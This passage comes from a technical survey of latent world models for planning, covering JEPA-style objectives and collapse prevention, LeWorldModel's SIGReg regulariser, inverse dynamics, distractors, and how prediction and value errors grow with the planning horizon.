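$$\lVert D(z_t) - o_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)$$

The decoder $D$ reconstructs the image from the latent state. The distribution $q$ is the encoder's estimate of the latent state after it receives the new image, and $p$ is the predictor's estimate before the image arrives. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ, so it adds a penalty for every detail the predictor could not predict.

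PlaNet plans with CEM. Its successor, Dreamer, instead learns a policy from the model's rollouts, and DreamerV3 (2023) applied the same approach to many kinds of tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which again gives compression and prediction separate objectives. Its compressor learns by filling in hidden parts of video frames, a method called masked autoencoding. A dynamics model learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier ones and the actions.

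Models that reconstruct images do not collapse, because one constant vector cannot produce many different images. But an object's effect on their loss depends on how many pixels it covers. A dot 10 pixels wide covers about 79 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. If errors per pixel are similar everywhere, drawing a changing background 0.2% more accurately lowers the loss more than drawing the dot does. A reconstruction model will therefore tend to encode the background, and it may leave out the dot if its capacity is too small for both.

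*Segment to Focus* (2026) shows that LAPO, which learns from video without action labels by predicting the next frame, can also learn irrelevant detail. When a video played behind the simulated robot, LAPO accurately reproduced the video, the camera shake and the robot's changing colours. A variant that counts errors only inside a mask drew the robot sharply and blurred the rest. But something outside the world model must supply the mask by identifying which pixels matter.

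### Predicting the latent state, and collapse

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, compares the predicted and actual next states in latent space. Its basic loss is $\lVert F(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$, where $z_{t+1}$ is the encoding of the image that actually followed. Because a JEPA has no decoder, the latent state does not need to account for every pixel.

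On its own, this loss causes collapse, because a constant latent state makes it exactly zero. Training can also lower the loss by shrinking the latent vectors, without learning anything. Making every vector ten times shorter cuts the squared error by a factor of 100.

DINO-WM (2024) avoids the problem by training only the predictor and keeping the encoder fixed. Its encoder is DINOv2, an image model pretrained on about 142 million images. This makes the state large, with roughly 200 times as many vectors per image as LeWorldModel uses, and the planner up to 48 times slower, according to Maes and colleagues.

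V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, learns its encoder by predicting the latent representation of hidden parts of a video. The targets come from a second encoder whose weights are a slow moving average of the first one's. A stop-gradient makes training treat these targets as fixed, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by moving the target toward the prediction. This works in practice, but as Maes and colleagues point out, training this way does not generally minimise any well-defined objective, so it is hard to prove when it will prevent collapse. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version for robots, then freezes the encoder and trains a predictor that also receives actions.

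PLDM, the model that Sobal and colleagues used for reward-free planning, trains its encoder from scratch and adds terms that keep the latent states spread out. For each component $d$ of the latent vector, a variance term adds a penalty of about

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_d)}\big)$$

whenever that component's standard deviation across a batch falls below 1. This rules out a constant, but 192 copies of one useful number would still pass. A covariance term therefore penalises components that vary together. With further terms for change over time and for predicting actions, PLDM's objective has seven terms and six weights to tune.

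### LeWorldModel's objective

LeWorldModel replaces these extra terms with one, called SIGReg, which pushes the latent states toward a standard Gaussian distribution. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert F(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

$$\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \int w(t)\, \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,i t\, u_m \cdot z_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 dt$$

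Testing whether latent states in 192 dimensions follow a Gaussian distribution is difficult, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional projections of them. It projects the $N$ latent states in a batch onto each of $M$ random directions $u_m$, which gives $N$ numbers $h$ per direction. The average of $e^{ith}$ over these numbers is their empirical characteristic function. For a standard Gaussian, the characteristic function is $e^{-t^2/2}$. SIGReg sums the squared difference between the two functions over a range of $t$, with weights $w(t)$, which is the classical Epps–Pulley test for normality. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are the same if their projections agree along every direction, and SIGReg approximates this condition by testing many random directions.

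If the encoder has collapsed, every number in a list is the same, so the average has magnitude 1 at every $t$. The Gaussian value at $t = 2$ is only 0.14, so the penalty is large. Shrinking the latent space also raises the penalty, because the target Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.

Maes and colleagues use 1,024 directions and $\lambda = 0.1$. They found that the number of directions hardly matters, so only the weight $\lambda$ needs tuning. They apply no stop-gradient to any part of the loss. The last layer of their encoder normalises its output, which interferes with SIGReg, so they had to add a projection layer after it. The whole model has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours.

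LeWorldModel tests what its latent state contains by training small networks, called probes, to read physical quantities from it. On Push-T, a linear probe's estimate of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, compared with 0.75 for PLDM and 0.98 for DINO-WM. On Cube, the gripper's position was easy to recover from all three models, but the block's orientation was not. In recordings altered so that an object jumped to a random place, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply. When an object changed colour instead, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant, so the model depends less on colour than on position.

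### Variety that costs nothing to predict

SIGReg requires the latent states in a batch to differ but doesn't specify what they should differ in. Suppose one component of the latent state has variance 1. If it records the lamp in the corridor example, which turns on and off at random, the best prediction is the average and the expected squared error is 1. If it records something that differs between episodes but never changes during one, such as the colour of the table, the error is 0. If it records the agent's position, the error can also fall to nearly 0, but only once the predictor has learned what the actions do. Latent prediction therefore tends to drop the lamp, which is useful, but it doesn't favour the agent's position over the table's colour, and the colour is easier to learn.

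In the standard tests the scenery is largely the same in every episode, so the encoder has little to represent besides positions. Random backgrounds remove that advantage. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel succeeded on 52% of Cube problems with random backgrounds, and on 78% after the addition of a training term that focuses the encoder on whatever moves. On LIBERO-Object, a set of robot-arm tasks with several objects in view, the same term raised success from 14% to 54%, though DINO-WM did better still. The 52% on Cube may be no better than chance, since random actions succeeded in 53% of attempts on the version of Cube used in *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

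Retuning SIGReg does not seem to help. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) found that LeWorldModel stayed collapsed in such scenes whether SIGReg's weight was a third of the default or three times the default.

A latent state can also vary with something that moves and still omit what the planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) calls this physical representation laziness and tests LeWorldModel for it in a scene with two balls. The red ball moves only when the agent acts on it, and the white ball bounces around by itself. The agent must bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so it needs both positions. Across pairs of frames, the distance between LeWorldModel's latent states had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the distance between the white ball's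 two positions, and −0.0008 with the distance between the red ball's. The latent distances therefore reflected the white ball's movement but not that of the ball the agent controls.

With a planning horizon of four steps, the planner succeeded in only 1.1% of episodes, where success meant bringing the red ball within one pixel of its target. Swapping SIGReg for VISReg, a newer regulariser that resists collapse more strongly, led to the same shortcut. This is likely because a model can predict the white ball without learning anything about actions, and the ball's position alone varies enough to satisfy the regulariser.

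Zhu and colleagues fixed this by adding a small network during training that recovers the objects' bounding boxes from the latent state. Success rose to 92.4% at four steps and from 0.0% to 62.1% at eight. On the four standard tasks, the same addition raised success by only two to five percentage points, so laziness is probably not a major problem there. The fix requires somebody to list the objects that matter, and in these experiments the simulator supplied their bounding boxes.

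### Predicting the action

An inverse dynamics model works backwards. It receives two consecutive latent states and predicts the action between them, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, add this action-prediction loss to the latent prediction loss as their only protection against collapse. If every latent state were the same, $h$ could do no better than predict the average action, and its error would equal the variance of the actions. It can reduce that error only if the latent states differ when the actions do.

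One experiment tested what the encoder keeps, using a world of coloured dots and a latent state of 64 numbers. With one dot under the agent's control, two directions in latent space carried nearly all the variation, one for each dimension of movement. Two independent dots used four directions, and two dots that moved together used two. Adding a dot that moved at random, unaffected by the agent, did not increase the number of directions. In the one-dot world, an action shifted the latent state by about the same amount wherever the dot was, although no term in the loss requires this.

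This objective can discard information that planning needs. In the corridor with the key and the door, the agent's cells before and after a step are enough to recover the action. Either the agent moved left or right, or it stayed put because it walked into the wall at its end of the corridor. The next cell also follows from the current cell and the action. An encoder that records only the cell therefore minimises both losses, but it leaves out whether the agent has the key, even though the agent's own actions determine this. If the agent stands in cell 3 without the key and the goal image shows it in cell 3 with the key, such a model puts the start and the goal at distance zero.

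Predicting the first action from two states several steps apart helps here. Suppose the agent was in cell 2 without the key and is back in cell 2 two steps later. It could have gone left and back or right and back. If it now has the key, it went left, so knowing whether it has the key helps predict the first action. Ivashkov and colleagues cite proofs that such multi-step objectives can recover the state relevant to control in finite problems with distractors, but say that none of the proofs covers their own setting, which has continuous states and single-step prediction. Multi-step inverse prediction can also fail when used alone. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that an earlier method, ACDF, combines it with forward prediction for this reason.

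Several groups add inverse dynamics to other objectives. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* uses it to remedy LeWorldModel's collapse. The same small network has to recover the action both from two encoded states and from a predicted one, which stops the predictor from storing information about actions where the encoder does not. *MotionJEPA* (2026) put a wood-texture background behind all four of LeWorldModel's tasks and found that inverse dynamics made planning more robust, although a loss based on the difference between successive images did better on average.

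Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, measured how much inverse dynamics leaves out by comparing two models. They trained one with only inverse dynamics and latent prediction, and the other also had to predict measured physical states, such as positions and velocities, from pairs of latent states. The added loss raised the success rate on all four tasks, with the largest gain on Reacher, from 63% to 85%. However, it requires those physical measurements during training, and plain video doesn't include them.

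### A second dot that the agent cannot move

Suppose that a TwoRoom scene contains a second dot that wanders around by itself. Each objective treats this dot differently.

A reconstruction model has to reproduce a moving object in the background, so its latent state keeps the object's position and its predictor has to track it. A model with enough capacity may succeed at its task anyway. Freed and colleagues found that DreamerV3 encoded the background of its images and could still lift a cube.

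DINO-WM keeps the dot too, because its frozen encoder represents whatever is visible. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) added moving yellow and magenta dots to PointMaze, a navigation task, and reports that DINO-WM's planning performance tended to drop, but stayed stable with an extra encoder on top, trained toward a bisimulation.

Whether LeWorldModel's state records the dot depends on how the dot moves. If the dot jumps at random, each component that records it adds prediction error, so training tends to remove it. A dot that glides and bounces is easy to predict, and the two-ball experiment showed that it can displace the agent's own dot from the state.

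Inverse dynamics drops the second dot no matter how it moves, which is ideal if the dot is irrelevant. In the two-ball task, though, the agent would lose track of the ball it has to avoid. *CF-JEPA* (2026) tries to solve this by using inverse dynamics to split the latent state into a part the agent controls and a part it doesn't, and reports better robustness than with the plain inverse loss.

Shen and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They added up to eight moving distractors that resembled the originals to TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube: extra dots, extra T-shaped blocks, or whole extra scenes with a robot arm. They tested each model with the same number of distractors it was trained with, so none was new to it. The table gives success rates in percent with 0, 1 and 8 distractors.

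| Model | TwoRoom | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 100 / 64 / 41 | 81 / 4 / 6 | 81 / 46 / 53 |
| Predictor on frozen DINOv2 features | 98 / 93 / 53 | 59 / 11 / 4 | 81 / 53 / 53 |
| ConfigWM | 97 / 97 / 94 | 49 / 47 / 36 | 83 / 74 / 68 |
| Random actions | 30 | 4 | 53 |

Adding one extra block to Push-T reduced LeWorldModel's performance to chance. In the TwoRoom scenes, training with distractors cannot easily solve this problem, because the agent's dot has a different colour in each episode and the encoder receives one frame at a time. No single frame shows which dot the agent moves, so the encoder has no basis for keeping that dot and dropping the others.

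ConfigWM, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, gets this information from a phrase such as "red ball", which its encoder receives along with the image. The encoder learned from matched images with and without the distractors. When the phrase named the wrong object, average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% for random actions, which is good evidence that the method's success depends on the phrase. Without distractors, ConfigWM solved far fewer Push-T problems than LeWorldModel.

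### How the methods compare

The most common comparison uses four tasks with goals 25 steps away and a budget of 50 steps. The figures below are success rates in percent. Liu and colleagues trained the two inverse-dynamics models and took the other models' results from Maes and colleagues. The averages for the first three rows come from *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026), and the random-action figures come from Shen and colleagues.

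| Method | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 | 79.5 |
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 | 84.8 |
| LeWorldModel | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |
| Inverse dynamics and latent prediction | 94 | 63 | 83 | 85 | 81.3 |
| The same, plus measured physical states | 100 | 85 | 98 | 87 | 92.5 |
| Random actions | 30 | – | 4 | 53 | – |

The averages hide the fact that no method that learns from images and actions alone is best on every task. The one-point gap between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM is too small to be meaningful, because a success rate of about 85% on 50 test problems has a standard error of about five points. Repeated experiments differ by more than that. LeWorldModel scored 96% on Push-T for Maes and colleagues, 91% for Zhu and colleagues and 81% for Shen and colleagues, who had recoloured the objects. On TwoRoom the three groups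 measured 87%, 84% and 100%. A score of 74% on Cube is less impressive than it looks, because random actions also do well there.

PLDM's result may also understate how well it can perform. Maes and colleagues chose its loss weights by searching 256 settings on Push-T and used the best one for every task, whereas its creators had tuned the weights for each environment. The chosen setting gave inverse dynamics a weight of zero. DINO-WM uses much more computation than LeWorldModel. When Maes and colleagues gave the two models the same computing budget, LeWorldModel did better on Push-T and Cube.

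A good state does not guarantee good plans. On TwoRoom, a linear probe recovered the agent's position equally well from LeWorldModel and PLDM, with a correlation of 0.996 for both, yet PLDM solved more problems. Maes and colleagues suggest that a world with two degrees of freedom is a poor match for a 192-dimensional Gaussian. The planner's scoring rule also matters. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that when a planner executes only the start of each plan, scoring the state at the end of that part repaired the results of LeWorldModel-style models on Push-T and TwoRoom.

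Direct comparisons between reconstruction and latent prediction are scarcer. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DINO-WM beat DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 at reaching goals in the original DINO-WM experiments, where none of them received rewards. This put DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage because they normally learn from rewards. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a probing study which found that training video models to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes their latent states informative about actions.

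Terver and colleagues' own study, which they revised in 2026, asks which design choices matter once the encoder is frozen. They started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time, on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks and on recordings of a real robot arm. These were the main findings about the state:

- Image encoders from the DINO family beat V-JEPA video encoders of the same size. The researchers suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so that when an object moves, only a few parts of the latent state change.
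- Predictors that received two frames did much better than those that received one, because one frame does not show velocity. The best training context was three frames in simulation and five for the real robot. Longer contexts did worse.
- Adding the robot's own joint or position readings consistently helped. Without them, a simulated arm reached the neighbourhood of its goal and then oscillated around it.
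- Larger encoders and predictors helped on the real-robot data but not in simulation.

Their best combination beat DINO-WM on all eight tests. Success rose from 64.1% to 78.8% on Wall, another navigation task, in which the agent must go through a door, and from 66.0% to 70.2% on Push-T. They compared it with V-JEPA 2-AC only on the three tests that use models trained on real-robot data. V-JEPA 2-AC did worse on two of these and better on the third, a simulated pick-and-place task, with 33.1% against 30.7%. The margins of error on the simulated tasks are seven points or more, so the ranking on that task could easily change.

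A planner's success does not always show that its predictor learned anything. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) replaced the trained predictor in a robot planner with one that had random weights and left everything else the same. On clean images, the planner closed a door in 27 of 30 attempts with the random predictor and 28 with the trained one, because the robot could succeed by greedily matching the latent states of intermediate target images. When the images contained simulated snow, a planner using the newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder succeeded 28 times with its trained predictor and never with an untrained one.

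## Prediction errors that grow with the planning horizon

The planner that closed a door with a random predictor had intermediate target images to follow, so it never had to plan far ahead. A planner that receives only a distant goal must either predict many steps ahead or estimate the remaining distance to the goal. Its prediction errors can build up along the rollout, its value estimates can go wrong in a similar way, and the number of possible plans grows with every step. All three problems make the success rate fall as the goal offset rises, but they need different remedies.

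### How one-step errors add up

Let $z_t$ be the true latent state after $t$ steps and $\hat z_t$ the predicted one, and let $\delta_t$ be the distance between them. Suppose that the predictor is wrong by at most $e$ on any single step from a correct state. Suppose also that it never stretches a difference by more than a factor $L$, so that two states a distance $\delta$ apart lead, under the same action, to predictions at most $L\delta$ apart. The predicted state at the next step is then wrong for two reasons. The predictor started from a state that was already wrong, and it made a fresh error:

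$$\delta_{t+1} \le L\,\delta_t + e$$

If the rollout starts from a correct state, the error is at most $e$ after one step, $e(1 + L)$ after two and $e(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. After $H$ steps the sum is

$$\delta_H \le e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $eH$ when $L = 1$. With $e = 0.01$, the bound behaves very differently for slightly different values of $L$:

| Stretch per step | After 25 steps | After 75 steps |
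|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.9$ | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $L = 1.1$ | 0.98 | 127 |

At $L = 1.1$, the bound doubles about every seven steps once the horizon is long. A predictor that is twice as accurate can therefore predict only about seven steps farther before the bound reaches the same level.

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved a version of this bound for random transitions, using the Wasserstein distance. They also showed that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's and the environment's stretch factors, provided the one-step error is at most $e$ everywhere. The bound can be exact for linear models without randomness. For example, if the true rule multiplies the state by 1.1 and the predictor multiplies it by 1.1 and adds 0.01, the error after 75 steps is 127.

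Some environments increase differences between states much more than others. On the open floor of TwoRoom, two dots that receive the same action stay the same distance apart, so $L = 1$. But if they head for the edge of the doorway one pixel apart, one may pass through while the other stops at the wall, and the gap widens with every further step. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) compared the effects of the system, the data and the training method on simulated and real systems, and found that the system's dynamics had the largest effect on the size and growth of long-range errors.

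The derivation assumed a correct starting state, but the encoder can be wrong. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) includes a term for this, $L^H e_0$, where $e_0$ is the initial error. With $L = 1.1$, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to 0.11 after 25 steps and 12.7 after 75. Replanning doesn't help if the encoder also makes an error on the new image.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, tested this weakness by training TD-MPC2 on clean images and then changing the background, lighting or camera position. It averaged 599 points over six simulated control tasks. The average rose to 778 when they trained the same kind of agent to produce matching latent states from heavily and lightly altered versions of an image, both in the encoder's output and at every step of a rollout.

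### What measured rollouts show

The bound describes a worst case, in which every step has the largest possible error and all the errors point in the direction that the model stretches most. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so with $L = 1$ and $e = 0.01$ they would typically add up to about 0.09 after 75 steps, rather than the bound's 0.75. The bound can also exceed the size of the latent space. LeWorldModel is trained to make its latent states follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions, where two unrelated states are about 20 apart, so a bound of 127 allows errors as large as those of a random guess.

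Measured errors grow with the planning horizon, but often slowly. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom had only 19% as much error after 75 environment steps as a prediction that nothing had moved. Gao and Xu rolled out LeWorldModel for 50 environment steps on four tasks and decoded the predicted states into images, in which drift became visible after about 20 steps.

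A model that predicts accurately over a few steps can be inaccurate over many. *HaM-World* (2026), which builds ideas from classical mechanics into its predictor, compares its model with TD-MPC2 on Reacher. As the prediction horizon grew from 3 to 20 steps, TD-MPC2's error rose from 3.34 to 3.68, while HaM-World's rose from 1.28 to 14.05. HaM-World was more accurate over the distance its planner uses, but much less accurate at 20 steps.

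A flat error curve can also be a bad sign. If $L$ is below 1, old errors fade, but so do real differences between states. *HaM-World* points out that this repeated shrinking can eventually map distinct states to nearly the same one. The planner then cannot tell its candidate plans apart, even though the error may look small.

Planning depends on errors in the cost, which need not match errors in the state. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves that the error in a candidate's cost is at most a constant times the error of its rollout, so an accurate rollout guarantees an accurate cost. An inaccurate rollout may still do no harm. For example, if the predictor's errors raise every candidate's cost by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Errors that favour some candidates over others are more harmful, because the search will tend to select the favoured candidates.

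### Training over several steps

One-step training always gives the predictor a state that came from a real image. During planning, the predictor instead receives its own earlier output, which it may never have met in training. The simplest remedy is to unroll the predictor during training as well and penalise the error at every step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{roll}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat z_{t+k} - z_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

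TD-MPC2 trains this way and can give later steps less weight. *HaM-World* phases in its rollout loss between 30% and 60% of the way through training, because long rollouts are not useful targets until the latent space has formed.

This remedy did not help LeWorldModel. When Gao and Xu added a rollout loss, average success on the four standard tasks fell from 85.8% to 79.0%. Success rose slightly on TwoRoom but fell from 74% to 58% on Cube. The true drop in the average may be smaller, because the original model averaged only 81.2% when they repeated its evaluation with seven random seeds. Gao and Xu suggest that the loss works poorly when later predictions depend on earlier ones. Another possible reason is that training does not hold the targets fixed, so LeWorldModel's encoder can reduce the loss by dropping details that are hard to predict many steps ahead, even if the planner needs them.

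### Predicting many steps in one jump

A predictor can also avoid chaining one-step predictions by taking a whole sequence of actions and returning the state at the end. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposed this for reinforcement learning. Predicting several steps at once introduces new errors less often, but the environment still amplifies them. If it multiplies differences by 1.1 per step, it multiplies them by 1.61 over five steps. With an error of 0.01 per five-step prediction, the error bound after 75 steps is about 21, compared with 127 for one-step predictions with the same error. The longer prediction is also harder to learn, so its error may not stay at 0.01.

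Gao and Xu built Fast-LeWorldModel on this idea. It receives the current latent state and up to five blocks of five actions, and predicts the state after each block directly from the current one. Average success rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, and a comparison over seven seeds showed a rise from 81.2% to 85.7%. Total planning time for the test fell from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds. Without training losses on the intermediate predictions, success was 84.5%, and a version of LeWorldModel that took 25 actions at once reached only 71.0%. All these tests used nearby goals.

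Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Step*, tested a similar model, the variable-length latent world model (VLWM), on goals up to 100 steps away. One predictor handles jumps of one to five blocks. They trained it on one-block jumps first, then added longer ones in stages while keeping the short ones in training. A 25-step plan can consist of one long jump or several shorter ones, so they tried three kinds of planner: one that uses jumps of a fixed length, one that picks lengths at random, and one that tends to start with long jumps and finish with short ones.

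The table gives success rates in percent for goals 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps away.

| Model and planner | Push-T | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 90 / 46 / 12 / 8 | 74 / 44 / 46 / 42 | 88 / 58 / 34 / 36 |
| VLWM, best planner for each setting | 94 / 60 / 20 / 12 | 74 / 54 / 54 / 50 | 96 / 80 / 70 / 68 |
| VLWM, long-to-short jumps of at most three blocks | 94 / 60 / 20 / 12 | 68 / 52 / 48 / 44 | 96 / 70 / 64 / 60 |

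At an offset of 100, success rises from 36% to 68% on TwoRoom and from 42% to 50% on Cube. These figures use whichever of the three planners did best in each setting, which a user could not know in advance. Averaged across the table, the best-planner figures are 13 percentage points higher than LeWorldModel's. With a single planner configuration throughout, the gain is between 6 and 9 points, and the last row shows the best configuration. The TwoRoom improvement remains, but the gain on Cube at offset 100 shrinks to two points. On Push-T, no planner solved more than 12% of the most distant problems.

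Du and colleagues attribute the gains at long offsets to less accumulated error. This is hard to confirm from their setup because every planner predicts only 25 environment steps ahead before executing the plan and observing the new state, so no rollout covers the 100 steps to the goal. LeWorldModel applies its predictor five times per plan and VLWM one to five times, so longer jumps can remove only the errors that accumulate within those five applications. Training on longer jumps also changes the encoder, and the new latent distances may guide the planner better, so a fair test would give both models the same encoder.

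### Short rollouts completed by a value function

Many agents avoid long rollouts by predicting a few steps and leaving the rest to a value function. They choose the actions that maximise

$$\hat r_t + \gamma\, \hat r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\, \hat r_{t+H-1} + \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat z_{t+H})$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\hat V$ estimates everything after the rollout ends. TD-MPC2 plans 3 steps ahead and HaM-World 6. DreamerV3 does not search at decision time, but it trains its policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, with a value estimate at the end.

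Increasing the rollout length $H$ lets prediction errors accumulate over more steps, while reducing it makes the plan's score depend more on the value estimate $\hat V$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 3$, 97% of any error in $\hat V$ carries into the score.

### The same chain in value learning

Agents usually learn value functions by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the estimated value of a state toward the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *GTRL* (2026) explains that information about a goal moves back one step per update, so the estimated value of a state $T$ steps from the goal depends on a chain of about $T$ updates, each of which inherits the error of the one before.

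If each update adds an error of at most $e$, the error $\varepsilon_k$ at a state $k$ steps from the goal satisfies

$$\varepsilon_k \le \gamma\,\varepsilon_{k-1} + e$$

This is the rollout recursion with $\gamma$ in place of $L$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the error bound at 100 steps is 0.63. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the true value 100 steps from the goal is only 0.37. A state one step closer is worth 0.0037 more, so a single error of 0.01 can make the farther state look better.

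Random errors cancel less reliably in value updates than in rollouts. When an update uses the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, so random errors become a consistent overestimate. In offline learning, the agent may also have no data on that action to correct the error.

An $n$-step return adds up $n$ recorded rewards before using a value estimate, which shortens the chain of updates. With $n = 25$, the value estimate for a state 100 steps from the goal depends on four updates instead of 100. If each update still adds an error of 0.01, the error bound falls from 0.63 to about 0.03.

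### Horizon reduction at a billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether enough data would overcome the problem without shortening the chain. They used four of the hardest OGBench tasks: arranging eight cubes, two button puzzles with a robot arm, and steering a simulated humanoid through a giant maze. They trained agents on each task with datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion recorded transitions. The agents received positions and other low-dimensional measurements instead of images, so a poor image encoder could not explain a failure.

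None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Neither larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, nor longer training was enough to master the tasks. On versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data, which suggests that the data collection method was not the problem.

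Park and colleagues isolated the value chain in a smaller experiment using the "combination lock", a long row of states in which an agent must choose the correct one of two actions at every state or return to the start. They compared one-step and 64-step versions of the same learning method on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. Both versions fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much farther from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer.

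On the four large tasks, $n$-step returns alone often improved results substantially, with the same network size and data. On a different set of tasks, it helped to split the policy into one part that chose an intermediate state and another that chose actions to reach it. Without such a split, success on the eight-cube task stayed near zero. The paper's own method, SHARSA, combines the two ideas. It samples several intermediate states that resemble the recorded behaviour, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates recorded actions to get there. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither reached 100% on all of them.

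These results are strong evidence that long chains of value updates are harmful, but $n$-step returns count the steps the recorded agent took, even if it wandered for 25 steps between states that are 10 steps apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind assume near-optimal behaviour within short segments.

A learned model can remove that assumption by predicting what the current policy would do. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) train a model to sample the state $n$ steps ahead under the policy, for any $n$, without generating the states in between. Average success over 100 OGBench tasks was 14% higher than for the strongest competing method. But training still builds the prediction for $n+1$ steps from the model's own prediction for $n$, so predictions are still chained, during training instead of planning. Chung,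 Lee and Oh therefore lengthen the horizon gradually and cap it.

*GTRL* describes a different way to shorten the chain, which combines the value of reaching a midpoint with the value of continuing from there to the goal. Each round doubles the distance covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 steps. The worst-case error can still grow in proportion to the distance, because each combination adds the errors of both halves.

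### When shortening the horizon loses information

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that a learner trained only on short segments may be unable to find the best policy, however much data it has. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 point per step, but using it even once triggers a large penalty at the end. An agent that takes the greedy action for 11 steps and then loses 20 points finishes with −9, while an agent that never takes it finishes with 0. If every training segment ends before the penalty, the greedy action looks better.

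This proof does not apply directly to $n$-step returns or SHARSA, which add a value estimate at the end of each segment. That estimate can carry the later penalty back to earlier states, but only if the state records whether the agent has been greedy. Another of their examples shows what happens when the representation merges states that lead to different endings. In the corridor, an encoder that leaves out the key merges such states, and no choice of $n$ will correct the values.

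Even a correct value function may not be enough. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) identifies a separate problem in the policy network, whose actions depend less on the goal as the goal gets farther away. Adding its proposed correction to an existing method, RIS, raised success from 21% to 47% in a large humanoid maze, but only from 3% to 13% in the giant one.

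### The number of possible plans

Even with a perfect predictor and value function, a planner that searched all the way to the goal would face more possible plans as the horizon grew. In the two-room floor plan, only one of about 1.1 trillion 20-step action sequences reaches the goal, and 9,000 random samples would almost certainly miss it. CEM does better when the cost function rewards partial progress, because each round of sampling can build on the last. It still has to search more dimensions as the plan gets longer. With two numbers per action, a 25-step plan in TwoRoom has 50 numbers to choose and a 100-step plan has 200.

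Gao and Xu say this is still a weakness of their model, since faster and more accurate predictions don't shrink the space of plans. A good value function helps more, because it lets the planner search only a few steps ahead. Gao and Xu suggest searching over longer units of behaviour instead of single actions.

Replacing one component at a time can show what causes a failure. If the planner still fails with a perfect simulator in place of its predictor, prediction error is not the main cause. If it then succeeds when the true number of remaining steps also replaces its cost, the cost or value estimate was at fault. If it still fails, the search is too weak for the horizon.

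## When distance between latent states does not show progress to the goal

You et al. ran a test of this kind on LeWorldModel. They removed the learned predictor, let the TwoRoom simulator execute every candidate plan, and encoded the resulting image. Success for goals 75 steps away was 19%, compared with 24% with the learned predictor. Giving CEM four times as many candidates raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of the four standard tasks. The remaining suspected cause of failure is the planning cost, the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's.

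### What the training losses leave open

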